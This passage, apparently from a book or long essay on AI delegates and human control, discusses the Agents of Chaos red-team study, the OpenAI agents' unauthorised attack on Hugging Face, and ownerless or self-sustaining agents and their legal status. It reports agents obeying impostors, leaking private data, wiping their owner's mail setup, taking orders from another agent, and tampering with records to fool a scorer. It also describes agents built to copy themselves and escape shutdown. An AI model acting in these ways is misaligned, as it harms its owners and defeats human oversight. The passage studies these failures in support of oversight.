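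The harm from not reviewing decisions is harder to see. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The owner of the lettings business may go years without such a day. When she then wants to replace her delegate, or to stop renting to tourists, she finds that nobody can tell her why the rents were set at their current levels or what her suppliers were promised. She still has the formal power to correct the delegate, but she no longer knows enough about its decisions to tell which ones need correcting.

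Reviewing therefore costs money now, while the loss of control it guards against would come later, if at all. Most people will skip review to save money, particularly if their rivals already have. An AI that answers to nobody doesn't have to wait for a principal or pay for review. As in an arms race, each party may want everyone to be more careful without being willing to go first. OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that safety may not advance as fast as capability.

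A rule that bound all the competitors would remove most of the disadvantage. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to write comprehension audits into their safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent auditors work inside their companies, but neither has promised to stop work that its own staff can't explain. A law requiring people to approve every action would be worse. Anthropic argues that it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in saying so, but its experiment with the testers supports the point.

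People who have to compete can still keep some control without much work by approving irreversible decisions themselves. Only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions that Anthropic examined appeared to be irreversible. If the same were true of the lettings delegate's decisions, the owner would have 16 to approve each day, which would take about half an hour. The true number would probably be higher, since a business signs more contracts than a programmer does. She would also lose some deals while the other side waited for her, as slow businesses did in Microsoft's simulated market.

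Reversible decisions also add up. She could refuse every eviction and sign every contract of sale herself, and still find that after five years of leaving small decisions about repairs, rents and suppliers to the delegate, she couldn't run the business without it.

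## Agents that stop answering to their owner: a red-team study and the Hugging Face incident

The owner of the lettings business can lose track of her delegate even while it is trying to do what she wants. It can also start doing things she doesn't want, because it has misunderstood her or followed somebody else. Principal–agent drift is when what a delegate does diverges, slowly or suddenly, from what its principal wants. Researchers deliberately provoked it in February 2026. In July it happened during a test at OpenAI, when about 700 agents joined an attack on another company, though nobody had ordered the attack.

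### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, memory and access to a chat server. The agents ran day and night on their own virtual machines, where they could run programs and edit files, including those that held their instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

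The paper reports eleven cases, most of them failures, and five attempts that didn't work. Agents obeyed strangers, gave away private data, mistook an impostor for their owner and passed harmful instructions to one another.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed in public that a secret existed, so she told it to delete her email. It had no tool for deleting an email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire mail setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then wiped the setup and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email in the account at the mail provider, and he had to manually reinstall software that had taken a long time to get working.

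Ash asked the stranger for confirmation before it acted, but never consulted the owner, who stood to lose the mail set-up.

Another researcher told Ash that he was short of time, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent refused to give out a Social Security number that appeared in an email. When the same person asked for the contents of the email, the agent sent everything, including the number.

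These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt.

### The owner is responsible, but the agent doesn't answer to him

When Ash does damage, people naturally look to its owner, because he configured it and can shut it down. Shapira and colleagues observe that agents and the people around them often treat the owner as responsible. They also name others who might share the blame for the lost mail set-up: the stranger who made the request, the programmers who gave the agent free access, and the company that trained the model.

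The agent doesn't reliably act as if it answers to its owner. Shapira and colleagues trace this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable picture of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The owner's special position is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, which a language model receives as the same kind of text as the owner's messages or a stranger's email. The model has no sure way to tell an instruction from something it is merely reading. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

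This is different from rebellion, because Ash still obeyed its owner whenever he spoke up. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking, and one of them used its apology to extract larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server. When its owner told it that it could stay, it immediately replied, "Understood. I'll stay." The owner could overrule the researcher only by stepping in, though, and people use delegates so that they don't have to be there.

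Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's owner from its principal. The owner keeps the agent running and can stop it. The principal gives it a mandate, which is authority to act on the principal's behalf, and can take that authority back. A software company might be the owner and its customer the principal. Ash's owner held both powers, but neither protected him during an exchange he didn't know about.

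### Misreadings, rival instructions and changed surroundings

Some drift comes from misread instructions, even when no one else is trying to direct the agent. A researcher asked Ash to monitor a file for signs that it had gone out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the set-up was complete. It had turned a small request into a permanent task, which the researcher might have prevented by saying when to stop.

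Clearer wording from the owner doesn't help much when the agent also receives instructions from others. The stranger who wanted her email deleted was one rival to Ash's owner, and the company behind a model can be another. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" while answering politically sensitive questions, such as ones about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the provider's service. A delegate can therefore fail its principal because of restrictions that she never agreed to and can't see.

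An agent's loyalty can also fail when its context changes, even if its instructions stay the same. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where it had already been talking with him, because his account number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, Ash accepted him as its owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files when he told it to.

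The changed context can be a document, such as the written constitution that another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt. The researcher could still edit it, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the constitution to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to reach an agent they hadn't approached.

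### Ten handovers

Agents that take on large jobs often pass parts of them to sub-agents, which may pass them on again. Suppose a man asks his delegate to find a care home near his sister that will let his mother keep her dog. The delegate briefs a sub-agent, which briefs another, and by the tenth handover the request may have become "the cheapest home within 50 kilometres".

If each handover keeps the man's intent with probability 0.95, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that it survives all ten is

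0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each handover succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is about 36 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten, each handover would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the true figure surely varies with the task.

How the sub-agents are arranged also matters. In a chain, one bad handover spoils everything after it. If the delegate instead briefed ten sub-agents directly, the chance that all ten understood would still be 0.60. But there would be only one misunderstanding every two jobs on average, and the delegate could redo just that part.

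The handovers are unlikely to fail independently. If all the agents run on the same model, they may misread the same requests. If the same 5 per cent of requests confuse every agent and the rest confuse none, the whole chain preserves the intent 95 per cent of the time. If each of the ten handovers instead spoils a different 5 per cent, the chain preserves only half. As long as each handover fails 5 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate must lie between 0.50 and 0.95. Shared blind spots therefore make a chain more likely to preserve the intent, although they make a second checker less useful, as with coding agents.

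The calculation treats intent as either kept or lost, so it misses small distortions that build up. If every agent leans slightly towards saving money, ten handovers can produce a much cheaper home than the man wanted, even though no single handover looks like a failure. The 0.95 figure is also unreliable when somebody is trying to divert the request, because an attacker can look for the weakest handover.

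Checking against the man's original instructions helps a great deal. If he reviews the work after the fifth handover and corrects any drift, only the last five handovers count, and his chance rises to 0.77. Sending his own words down the chain would also help, because the tenth agent could compare its orders with them. Otherwise it knows only its immediate delegator, who, as Ferreira points out, may not be the ultimate principal. If its orders were already wrong, it can carry them out perfectly and still fail the man.

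### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obtained a limited amount of the company's private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that no human directed these actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Two METR staff members later spent six days at OpenAI investigating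 the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed an AI representative for every person, worked with them.

The agents understood their task, since their instructions made clear that they could use only one method and would fail if they used another. But some tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

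Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got it. According to METR, the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand the scorer so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. The version OpenAI was using didn't check how agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

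METR's evidence on motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. Three people could not read it all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search and summarise it. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have made the agents look better than they were. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with records to mislead the scorer, but false records would also mislead an owner.

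### Taking orders from one another

According to METR's account of the incident, OpenAI started the agents separately and gave them their own tasks. One of them then began handing out work, and while it was active it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments. Recipients often passed the work on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to that agent. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that, soon after the incident, one AI executive asked whether there had been "value drift" between a top-level agent and its sub-agents. METR's account doesn't quite fit that description.

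Nobody at OpenAI had put this agent in charge. Even if every handover had kept its intent perfectly, the result wouldn't have served OpenAI.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them paused for this reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, treating the message as authorisation. Like Ash, it had sought permission from someone who couldn't give it. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a principal could have lost the result she was relying on because her agent was helping agents she had never heard of.

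Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some refused and called it unethical. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that METR's search found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human. The agents influenced one another, so their decisions to join weren't independent. A company that tested agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

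In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games, OpenAI's agents cooperated well, but control failed. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Developers who want delegates that can keep two countries out of an arms race will have to train them to work with other agents without taking orders from those agents.

### Test settings and fixable faults

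Both cases happened in unusual conditions. Researchers were attacking Ash, which ran on experimental software and had far more freedom than a careful owner would allow. At OpenAI, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, and the test lacked many of the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on these tasks. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the commentator Vivek Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

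Some of the faults have simple fixes. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in an agent's instructions, so that a stranger can't impersonate him by changing a display name. The agents also withstood some attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a request made under false authority. Another warned a fellow agent that a researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

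OpenAI changed a good deal after the incident:

- It locked away the research model and paused some training of its newest models.
- It tightened the isolation of its test environments.
- It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
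- It is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

These measures should make a repeat less likely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so this doesn't show how well they would detect something new. People also missed warnings. An internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how significant this was.

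A hundredfold reduction may also leave many failures. If unprotected agents did something seriously unauthorised in 1 of every 100 tasks, protected ones would do it in 1 of every 10,000, and a service handling a million such tasks a day would still have 100 failures daily. Ordinary errands give an agent much less reason to break rules than an impossible hacking task does, so the real rate should be far lower. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

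Shapira and colleagues think some of the faults come from language models themselves, not just from poor engineering. Because a language model can't reliably tell instructions from other text, they expect strangers to keep finding ways to instruct it. Developers can limit the damage without solving this problem. For example, a mail program could refuse to erase an account unless the owner typed a password, even if someone had persuaded the agent to erase it. But each such limit brings back some of the interruptions owners hoped to avoid.

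Teaching agents to distrust people can also lead them to shut out their real owner. A researcher emailed two of the agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both rightly refused to believe him. But they checked by messaging the owner's chat account, which the email had said was stolen, and believed the reply that all was well. If the story had been true, they would have obeyed the thief and ignored their owner. The more firmly a delegate ignores strangers, the more its owner needs another way to prove who she is, such as a recovery key left with a solicitor.

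OpenAI never had to prove to its agents that it was in charge. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that they ran on the company's own computers throughout, so somebody could have shut those computers down as a last resort. Most owners of delegates will have a similar power, if only by closing an account, but an agent that never had an owner may have nobody who can shut it down. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eleven days after the agents started exchanging messages.

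## Agents with no owner: from Truth Terminal to self-sustaining software

OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned the computers they ran on. An ownerless agent is an AI agent whose authority can't be traced to any identifiable person or organisation, so there may be nobody able to stop it when it does something wrong. It also represents no human's interests in negotiations, although the delegate argument assumes that every powerful AI will represent someone's. The best-known candidate is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became a cryptocurrency millionaire in 2024.

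### What Truth Terminal's keeper controlled

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, let two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other unsupervised. Among other things, they invented a joke religion based on an obscene internet picture. Ayrey trained Meta's open model Llama on conversations like these and connected it to an account on X, where it began posting in June.

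In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen chatted with the bot and gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, which went to Ayrey's wallet, according to the timeline in *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction of the episode. On 10 October an anonymous user launched GOAT, a cryptocurrency named after the joke religion. The bot endorsed it and received tokens from fans. When the price reached $0.52, its 1.93 million tokens made it a millionaire, as the philosopher Seth Lazar recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024). Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* puts the peak value of its holdings at more than $66 million in early 2025, almost all of it in coins from fans. The coins have since lost much of that value.

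Accounts differ widely on how much Truth Terminal did alone. Hu, Liu and Rong write in *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) that it independently manages its X account and its wallet. a16z, Andreessen's own firm, describes it in *Truth Terminal* as generating its posts independently, and The Information reported that it promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. But Lazar observes that it could act only through Ayrey, who filtered out racist posts and chose which messages it replied to. Solana Compass adds that it can't post without his approval, and that by December 2024 moving the money required sign-off from him and other members of a council.

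The timeline contradicts The Information's version. At 1.16 a.m. on 11 October, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed GOAT, and it did so twelve minutes later. Ayrey has also acknowledged his control, and IQ.wiki quotes him as writing that he manages the wallet. His word deserves some weight because he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens himself, and such admissions undermine the legend of an autonomous bot that made the coins valuable. The price once plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts.

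Choosing among drafts can give a keeper a great deal of control, even if the model writes every word. Suppose the bot would praise a certain coin in one draft out of five. If its keeper asks for eight drafts, the chance that at least one of them praises the coin is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

and he can publish that one. Ayrey describes a more modest role. When a draft looks harmful, he asks for others and picks the one that best matches what the AI seems to want. Outsiders can't check this. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Since Ayrey and the bot both have access to the account and the key to the wallet, nobody else can tell which of them acted.

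Under Ferreira's distinction, Ayrey is the bot's owner because he keeps it running and can stop it. But he is an unusual principal, since he tries to do what the bot wants, and Lazar calls him the agent's agent. In an interview for CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer, whom Solana Compass cites, counters that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them. If so, Ayrey has to guess at wishes that don't exist between prompts, and some of the wishes he serves are probably his own.

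Truth Terminal therefore isn't an ownerless agent, although Ayrey wants to make it a "sovereign, independent entity" (Pandey 2025, *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*). In January 2025 he announced a foundation that could hire staff and buy chips for the bot. He also plans for a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to hold the bot's wallets until the law lets an AI own things.

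### Locking people out

At least two parties can shut down an ordinary agent. Its owner can stop paying for it, and the company that supplies its language model can close the account. Running an open model, which anyone can download, removes the company's ability to do this. Hu and colleagues describe how developers try to remove the owner's ability too.

The agent's money is kept on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain and check. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend its money. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. If the key exists only there, no person can spend the agent's money. The chip can also issue a proof that the program inside matches a published version, so outsiders can check that nobody has tampered with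 it. The proof doesn't show whether the person who wrote the program had good intentions.

Hu and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it acts without continuous supervision, even if a higher power could take control. They call it sovereign only if no higher power can override its decisions. They point out that removing the need to trust a person often just shifts that trust to code, hardware or a governance process. The agent still depends on whoever made its chip, and someone can stop it by unplugging the machine unless it has copies elsewhere.

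People can have respectable reasons for wanting such an agent. Those Hu and colleagues interviewed cared about privacy, censorship and community ownership. Suppose a village's treasurers have twice stolen from its flood fund. The villagers could hand the money to a sealed agent that pays for repairs under rules they agreed on beforehand, so that no future treasurer could access it.

But the seal doesn't make the language model inside any more reliable. If a builder sends a convincing photograph of damage that never happened, the agent pays him, and the villagers can't correct the agent before he sends another. Ash's owner could at least reinstall its mail software, but the villagers had already given up the power to repair their agent.

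By December 2024, thousands of these agents were in use, and Hu and colleagues put their total market value at $10 billion. That figure reflects what speculators paid for tokens and is weak evidence of how much the agents could do without people.

### Software that pays its own way

A sealed agent stops when its money runs out, unless it can earn more. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts online without needing continuing human participation. It must have four properties:

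- Operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods when conditions change.

Such an agent could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer gives it a lasting goal, such as making money, and that it doesn't rewrite that goal. Its behaviour would still reflect what the developer once wanted, but nobody could change the goal.

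They describe four levels of independence, beginning with agents that rely on a human sponsor. An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

A self-sustaining agent has to pay for running its language model, using outside tools, renting computers, transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite one AI company's figure of about a dollar an hour for running its model. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so the comparison shows only that earnings and costs are close.

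At the third level, the agent can replace copies of itself faster than others shut them down, but it may still die out. Suppose each copy produces an average of 12 new ones a year and is shut down at an average rate of 10 a year, independently of the others. In the standard model of such populations, a single copy and all its descendants die out with probability 10/12, or about 83 per cent. Starting from ten copies, the probability is (10/12)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. Companies that rent out computers therefore have a much better chance of stopping such an agent if they act while it has few copies.

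A fully self-sovereign agent, the fourth level, can also revise its own code and strategy when platforms try to stop it.

Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility but name several barriers. Most tests give an agent one isolated task, so they don't show whether it could earn enough to keep running for months in a changing market. Many websites ban automated accounts and require proof of identity. Strangers can trick an agent into giving away its money. An agent that rewrites its own methods may damage ones that worked. Most existing agents with their own wallets depend on issuing joke currencies, which leaves them exposed to a single change in a platform's rules.

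Two developments since March 2026 bear on some of these barriers, but neither shows an agent supporting itself in a real market while platforms try to exclude it. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents organised themselves for days without human direction, but they ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense and earned nothing. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the strongest models bargained well with simulated suppliers, but people had set up the shop.

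If agents do manage to support themselves, the need to earn money could change how they behave. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for revenue may discover that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer had a harmless purpose. Training it to respect the law would reduce this risk but not remove it. They also expect such agents to hire people through sites like RentaHuman, where AI agents can already pay humans for physical tasks. A courier working for one would be taking orders that no person had given, and the profits from his work might go towards running more copies of the agent.

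### A company with no members

An agent can control a wallet without any legal rights, but only a legal person can sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay. Courts currently look to the people behind the software. In a 2025 case that Qu and colleagues cite, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

A company is already a legal person, however, and the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a limited liability company, or LLC, could exist with no human owning or controlling it. An LLC is legally separate from its owners, called members, and can own property in its own name. Suppose a woman forms an LLC with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a certain program decides. She then resigns as its only member. If the LLC survives her resignation, the program in effect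 controls a legal person, even though the law has never recognised software as one.

Whether an LLC can survive without members depends on the statute. A number of American states base their law on a uniform act that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Under such an act, Bayern's argument works only if the founder's agreement can override this rule. A judge could well decide that it can't, since a legislature that gave a company 90 days to find a new member presumably wanted it to have one. Even if the judge agreed with Bayern, a bank might refuse to open an account for a company whose controller it couldn't identify.

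Closing this gap would change little, because the founder could pay a retired neighbour, say, €50 a year to remain the sole member and sign whatever the program sends him. The company would then meet the rule, and the public record would name a human. But he wouldn't know what the company does, and it wouldn't act on his wishes. He would be its principal in name only, though a court could at least question him.

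### Registering without a principal

Technical standards for identifying agents mostly rely on a chain of authority. A shop that receives an order from an agent can trace the agent to a person or company, and trusts the agent as far as it trusts them. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a procedure for agents with no person or company behind them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Morrison submitted as an individual in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no endorsement as a standard and expires on 8 January 2027.

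Under the proposal, an ownerless agent applies to join a permanent, checkable register, naming itself as both applicant and beneficiary. The register charges for this and can make admission conditional on payment. Once registered, the agent can earn a share of the fee whenever somebody pays to look up its identity record. Morrison reports that rival drafts either require a human or organisational principal or leave the case of ownerless agents undefined.

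Agents could cheat by paying one another for pointless look-ups and counting the money as earnings. Morrison suggests crediting only what remains after fees. If the register took 10 per cent of each payment and two agents paid each other €100, each would receive €90 and end up €10 poorer. He also recommends refusing payments that an agent makes to itself and capping its earnings relative to the fees it has paid.

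These rules protect the register's accounts, but they do little for anyone an agent harms. An agent counts as ownerless if a certain field in its credential is empty, so a fraudster could make an agent he controls qualify by leaving that field empty. The entrance fee shows that somebody had money, but it doesn't identify anyone who must pay compensation. A refundable deposit, which a court could award to victims, would do more for the shop. Registries that require a named human behind each agent would turn such an agent away.

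### Refusing legal capacity or granting some of it

Legislatures could refuse ownerless agents any legal capacity, so that they couldn't own property, make contracts or sue. Drago and Laine have proposed part of this, a ban on AI systems owning assets. Every party the law recognised would then be a human being or an organisation answerable to human beings, which the delegate argument requires, and nobody could escape a debt by blaming it on a program with its own legal rights.

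The refusal wouldn't stop the agent from spending from its wallet, though, because a private key works whether or not the law recognises whoever uses it. If an ownerless agent hired the courier and didn't pay him, he might have no contract with anyone and no defendant to sue. Refusal therefore works well only when investigators can find a developer or somebody who profits.

Other writers would give agents a limited legal status, mainly so that courts have something to act against. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (October 2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can grant separately. A legislature could make an agent answerable for its contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Courts already treat ships in a similar way, allowing a creditor to have a ship arrested in port even if its owner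 is hidden behind foreign companies. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), in the *Yale Law Journal*, also describes legal personhood as a flexible, political concept that has changed throughout American history.

Qu and colleagues would let people sue and fine such an agent and require it to carry insurance, but they warn that full personhood could shield the people behind it from liability. Suppose a man releases an agent with €2,000 in its wallet and it causes €500,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims recover at most 0.4 per cent of their losses. Qu and colleagues would therefore also hold liable anyone who materially enabled or profited from the agent, especially if they had left out required safeguards.

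Compulsory insurance would help even when nobody could find that man. If the chance of such an accident were 1 per cent a year, an insurer would need to charge at least €5,000 a year to cover it. An agent that couldn't pay the premium would have to stop trading with anyone who checked for insurance, leaving the agents that could pay for the harm they were likely to do.

All this requires a court that can reach the agent's money, but the sealed hardware that prevents a dishonest treasurer from stealing the funds also prevents court officers from seizing them. A judge could order currency exchanges and computer-rental companies not to deal with the agent, which would work in countries that cooperated. Lawmakers could also offer legal status only to agents whose funds a court can freeze, but an agent built to commit fraud would have no reason to accept.

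Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue would make humans safer. They are concerned about capable AIs whose goals conflict with ours. If humans can switch such an AI off or take everything it has, it may do best by attacking first, and humans who expect this have a reason to attack too. These rights would let AIs and humans trade, which would give both sides something to lose by attacking. Suppose an AI could seize €40 million by an attack that ended all trade, or earn €10 million a year by trading. If it is patient enough and expects trade to last more than four years, trading is the better choice.

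The agreement works only if the AI expects courts to enforce its contracts against humans and wants something that humans can supply. If machines eventually did all useful work more cheaply than humans, the €10 million might shrink to almost nothing, and the rights would then give the AI little reason for restraint.

Property rights would also let ownerless agents accumulate wealth, and they have no households to support. If they began with 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth, and theirs grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would hold 10 per cent after about 72 years. By then much bargaining would involve parties that represented no human, and people would have standing with these agents only as long as they had something to trade or a court that could enforce their claims. A limited legal status that made agents liable for their debts and required them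 to carry insurance, but capped what they could own, would slow this accumulation.

Legislators would also have to decide who speaks for an agent in court. If Truth Terminal could own its wallet, somebody like Ayrey would probably still choose among its drafts, including its instructions to its lawyer. That person could direct a fortune that legally belonged to the agent, and tell the agent's creditors that the decisions were not his. A court could prevent this by holding that anyone who chooses which of an agent's outputs take effect is its principal, regardless of how the agent is registered.

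## Agents that outlive their principals: the Thellusson will as a precedent

An AI agent can outlive its human owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo and colleagues), which favours a limited legal status for some agents, describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and harms somebody years later. Unlike an agent that never had an owner, this one still carries out a person's wishes, but that person can no longer change them. Lawyers call this kind of control the dead hand and have argued about it for centuries.

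### What happens to an agent's authority

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act as her agent. Under the Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), it ends when she dies. If a woman authorises her nephew to sell her flat and dies before he signs the contract, he can no longer sign it for her.

In *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004), Michigan's highest court held that a principal's death doesn't undo what the agent had already completed. The Montana Code Annotated's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* also covers some acts after the death. If an agent signs a contract in good faith, without actually knowing that the principal has died, the contract generally binds whoever inherits from the principal.

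These rules assume a human agent. Kleinberger (2011) argues in a textbook on agency law that a computer program can't be an agent at all. A delegate's practical power comes from its access to accounts, which lasts until somebody closes them. Suppose the woman's delegate signs three contracts on Wednesday, while an email from the hospital sits unread in the inbox it manages. Montana's test depends on what the agent knew, and it is hard to say whether the delegate knew.

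A trust avoids the problem. The woman gives her property to trustees, who hold it for other people on terms she sets. Because the trustees legally own the property, they don't need her continuing authority. She could appoint a trust company and instruct it to follow her delegate's investment decisions after she dies. A court might object to trustees handing over so much of their judgement, but the company could review the decisions just closely enough to satisfy the court.

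### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a banker's son, moved to England in 1760 and grew rich from finance, trade and sugar plantations in the Caribbean. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) puts his fortune at about £800,000 when he died in 1797. He left more than £2,000 a year to his widow and legacies to his children. His sons had already received a good deal. About £600,000 remained, more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790.

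The will put this money in a trust. The trustees had to spend the income on land, and the income from that land on more land, until all of Thellusson's sons had died, along with every grandson or later descendant through those sons who was alive or in the womb when Thellusson died. They would then divide everything into three parts, one for the eldest male descendant of each son. Nobody alive at Thellusson's death could receive any of the accumulated fund.

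The lowest estimate in the court report put the fund at over £19 million if the last of these people lived another 70 years and the money earned 5 per cent. Politicians feared that a private fortune of that size would endanger the state. Thellusson's family went to court within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" that the family was entitled to attack it, but he found that it broke no rule and upheld it in 1799. The House of Lords agreed in 1805.

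Loughborough couldn't change the law as a judge, so he introduced a bill in Parliament. One side of the debate presented it as a remedy for "posthumous avarice". It passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800, which let a will accumulate income only for certain periods, such as 21 years after the testator's death or the childhood of someone alive at that time. The act didn't apply to Thellusson's will, in which he had asked the legislature to leave his arrangements alone.

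The fund accumulated until the last of nine people named by the will's terms died in 1856. By 1859 it held little more than £500,000, less than it started with. Compounding at 5 per cent a year, it would have reached about £10.7 million.

Legal costs, which legal writers have blamed for the shortfall, explain only part of it. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost around £150,000. If the trust had paid that whole sum on the first day, it would have lost about £2.7 million of later growth, roughly a quarter of what was missing. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, said that the estate brought in nearly £20,000 a year at Thellusson's death and only about £22,000 in 1831. He blamed the Court of Chancery, which had taken over the supervision of the trust. Even at the initial return of a little over 3 per cent, careful reinvestment should have produced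 some £4 million by the end of the trust.

The 1800 act therefore had nothing to do with the failure of Thellusson's plan. Quarrelsome heirs and slow, expensive management were enough.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin's bequests went better, though not as he expected. According to DeLeon (1993), the idea came from a French mathematician's parody in which a man called Fortunate Richard leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin thanked the Frenchman and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. In his will, quoted in *Ben's Life and Will*, he wrote that he wished "to be useful even after my Death".

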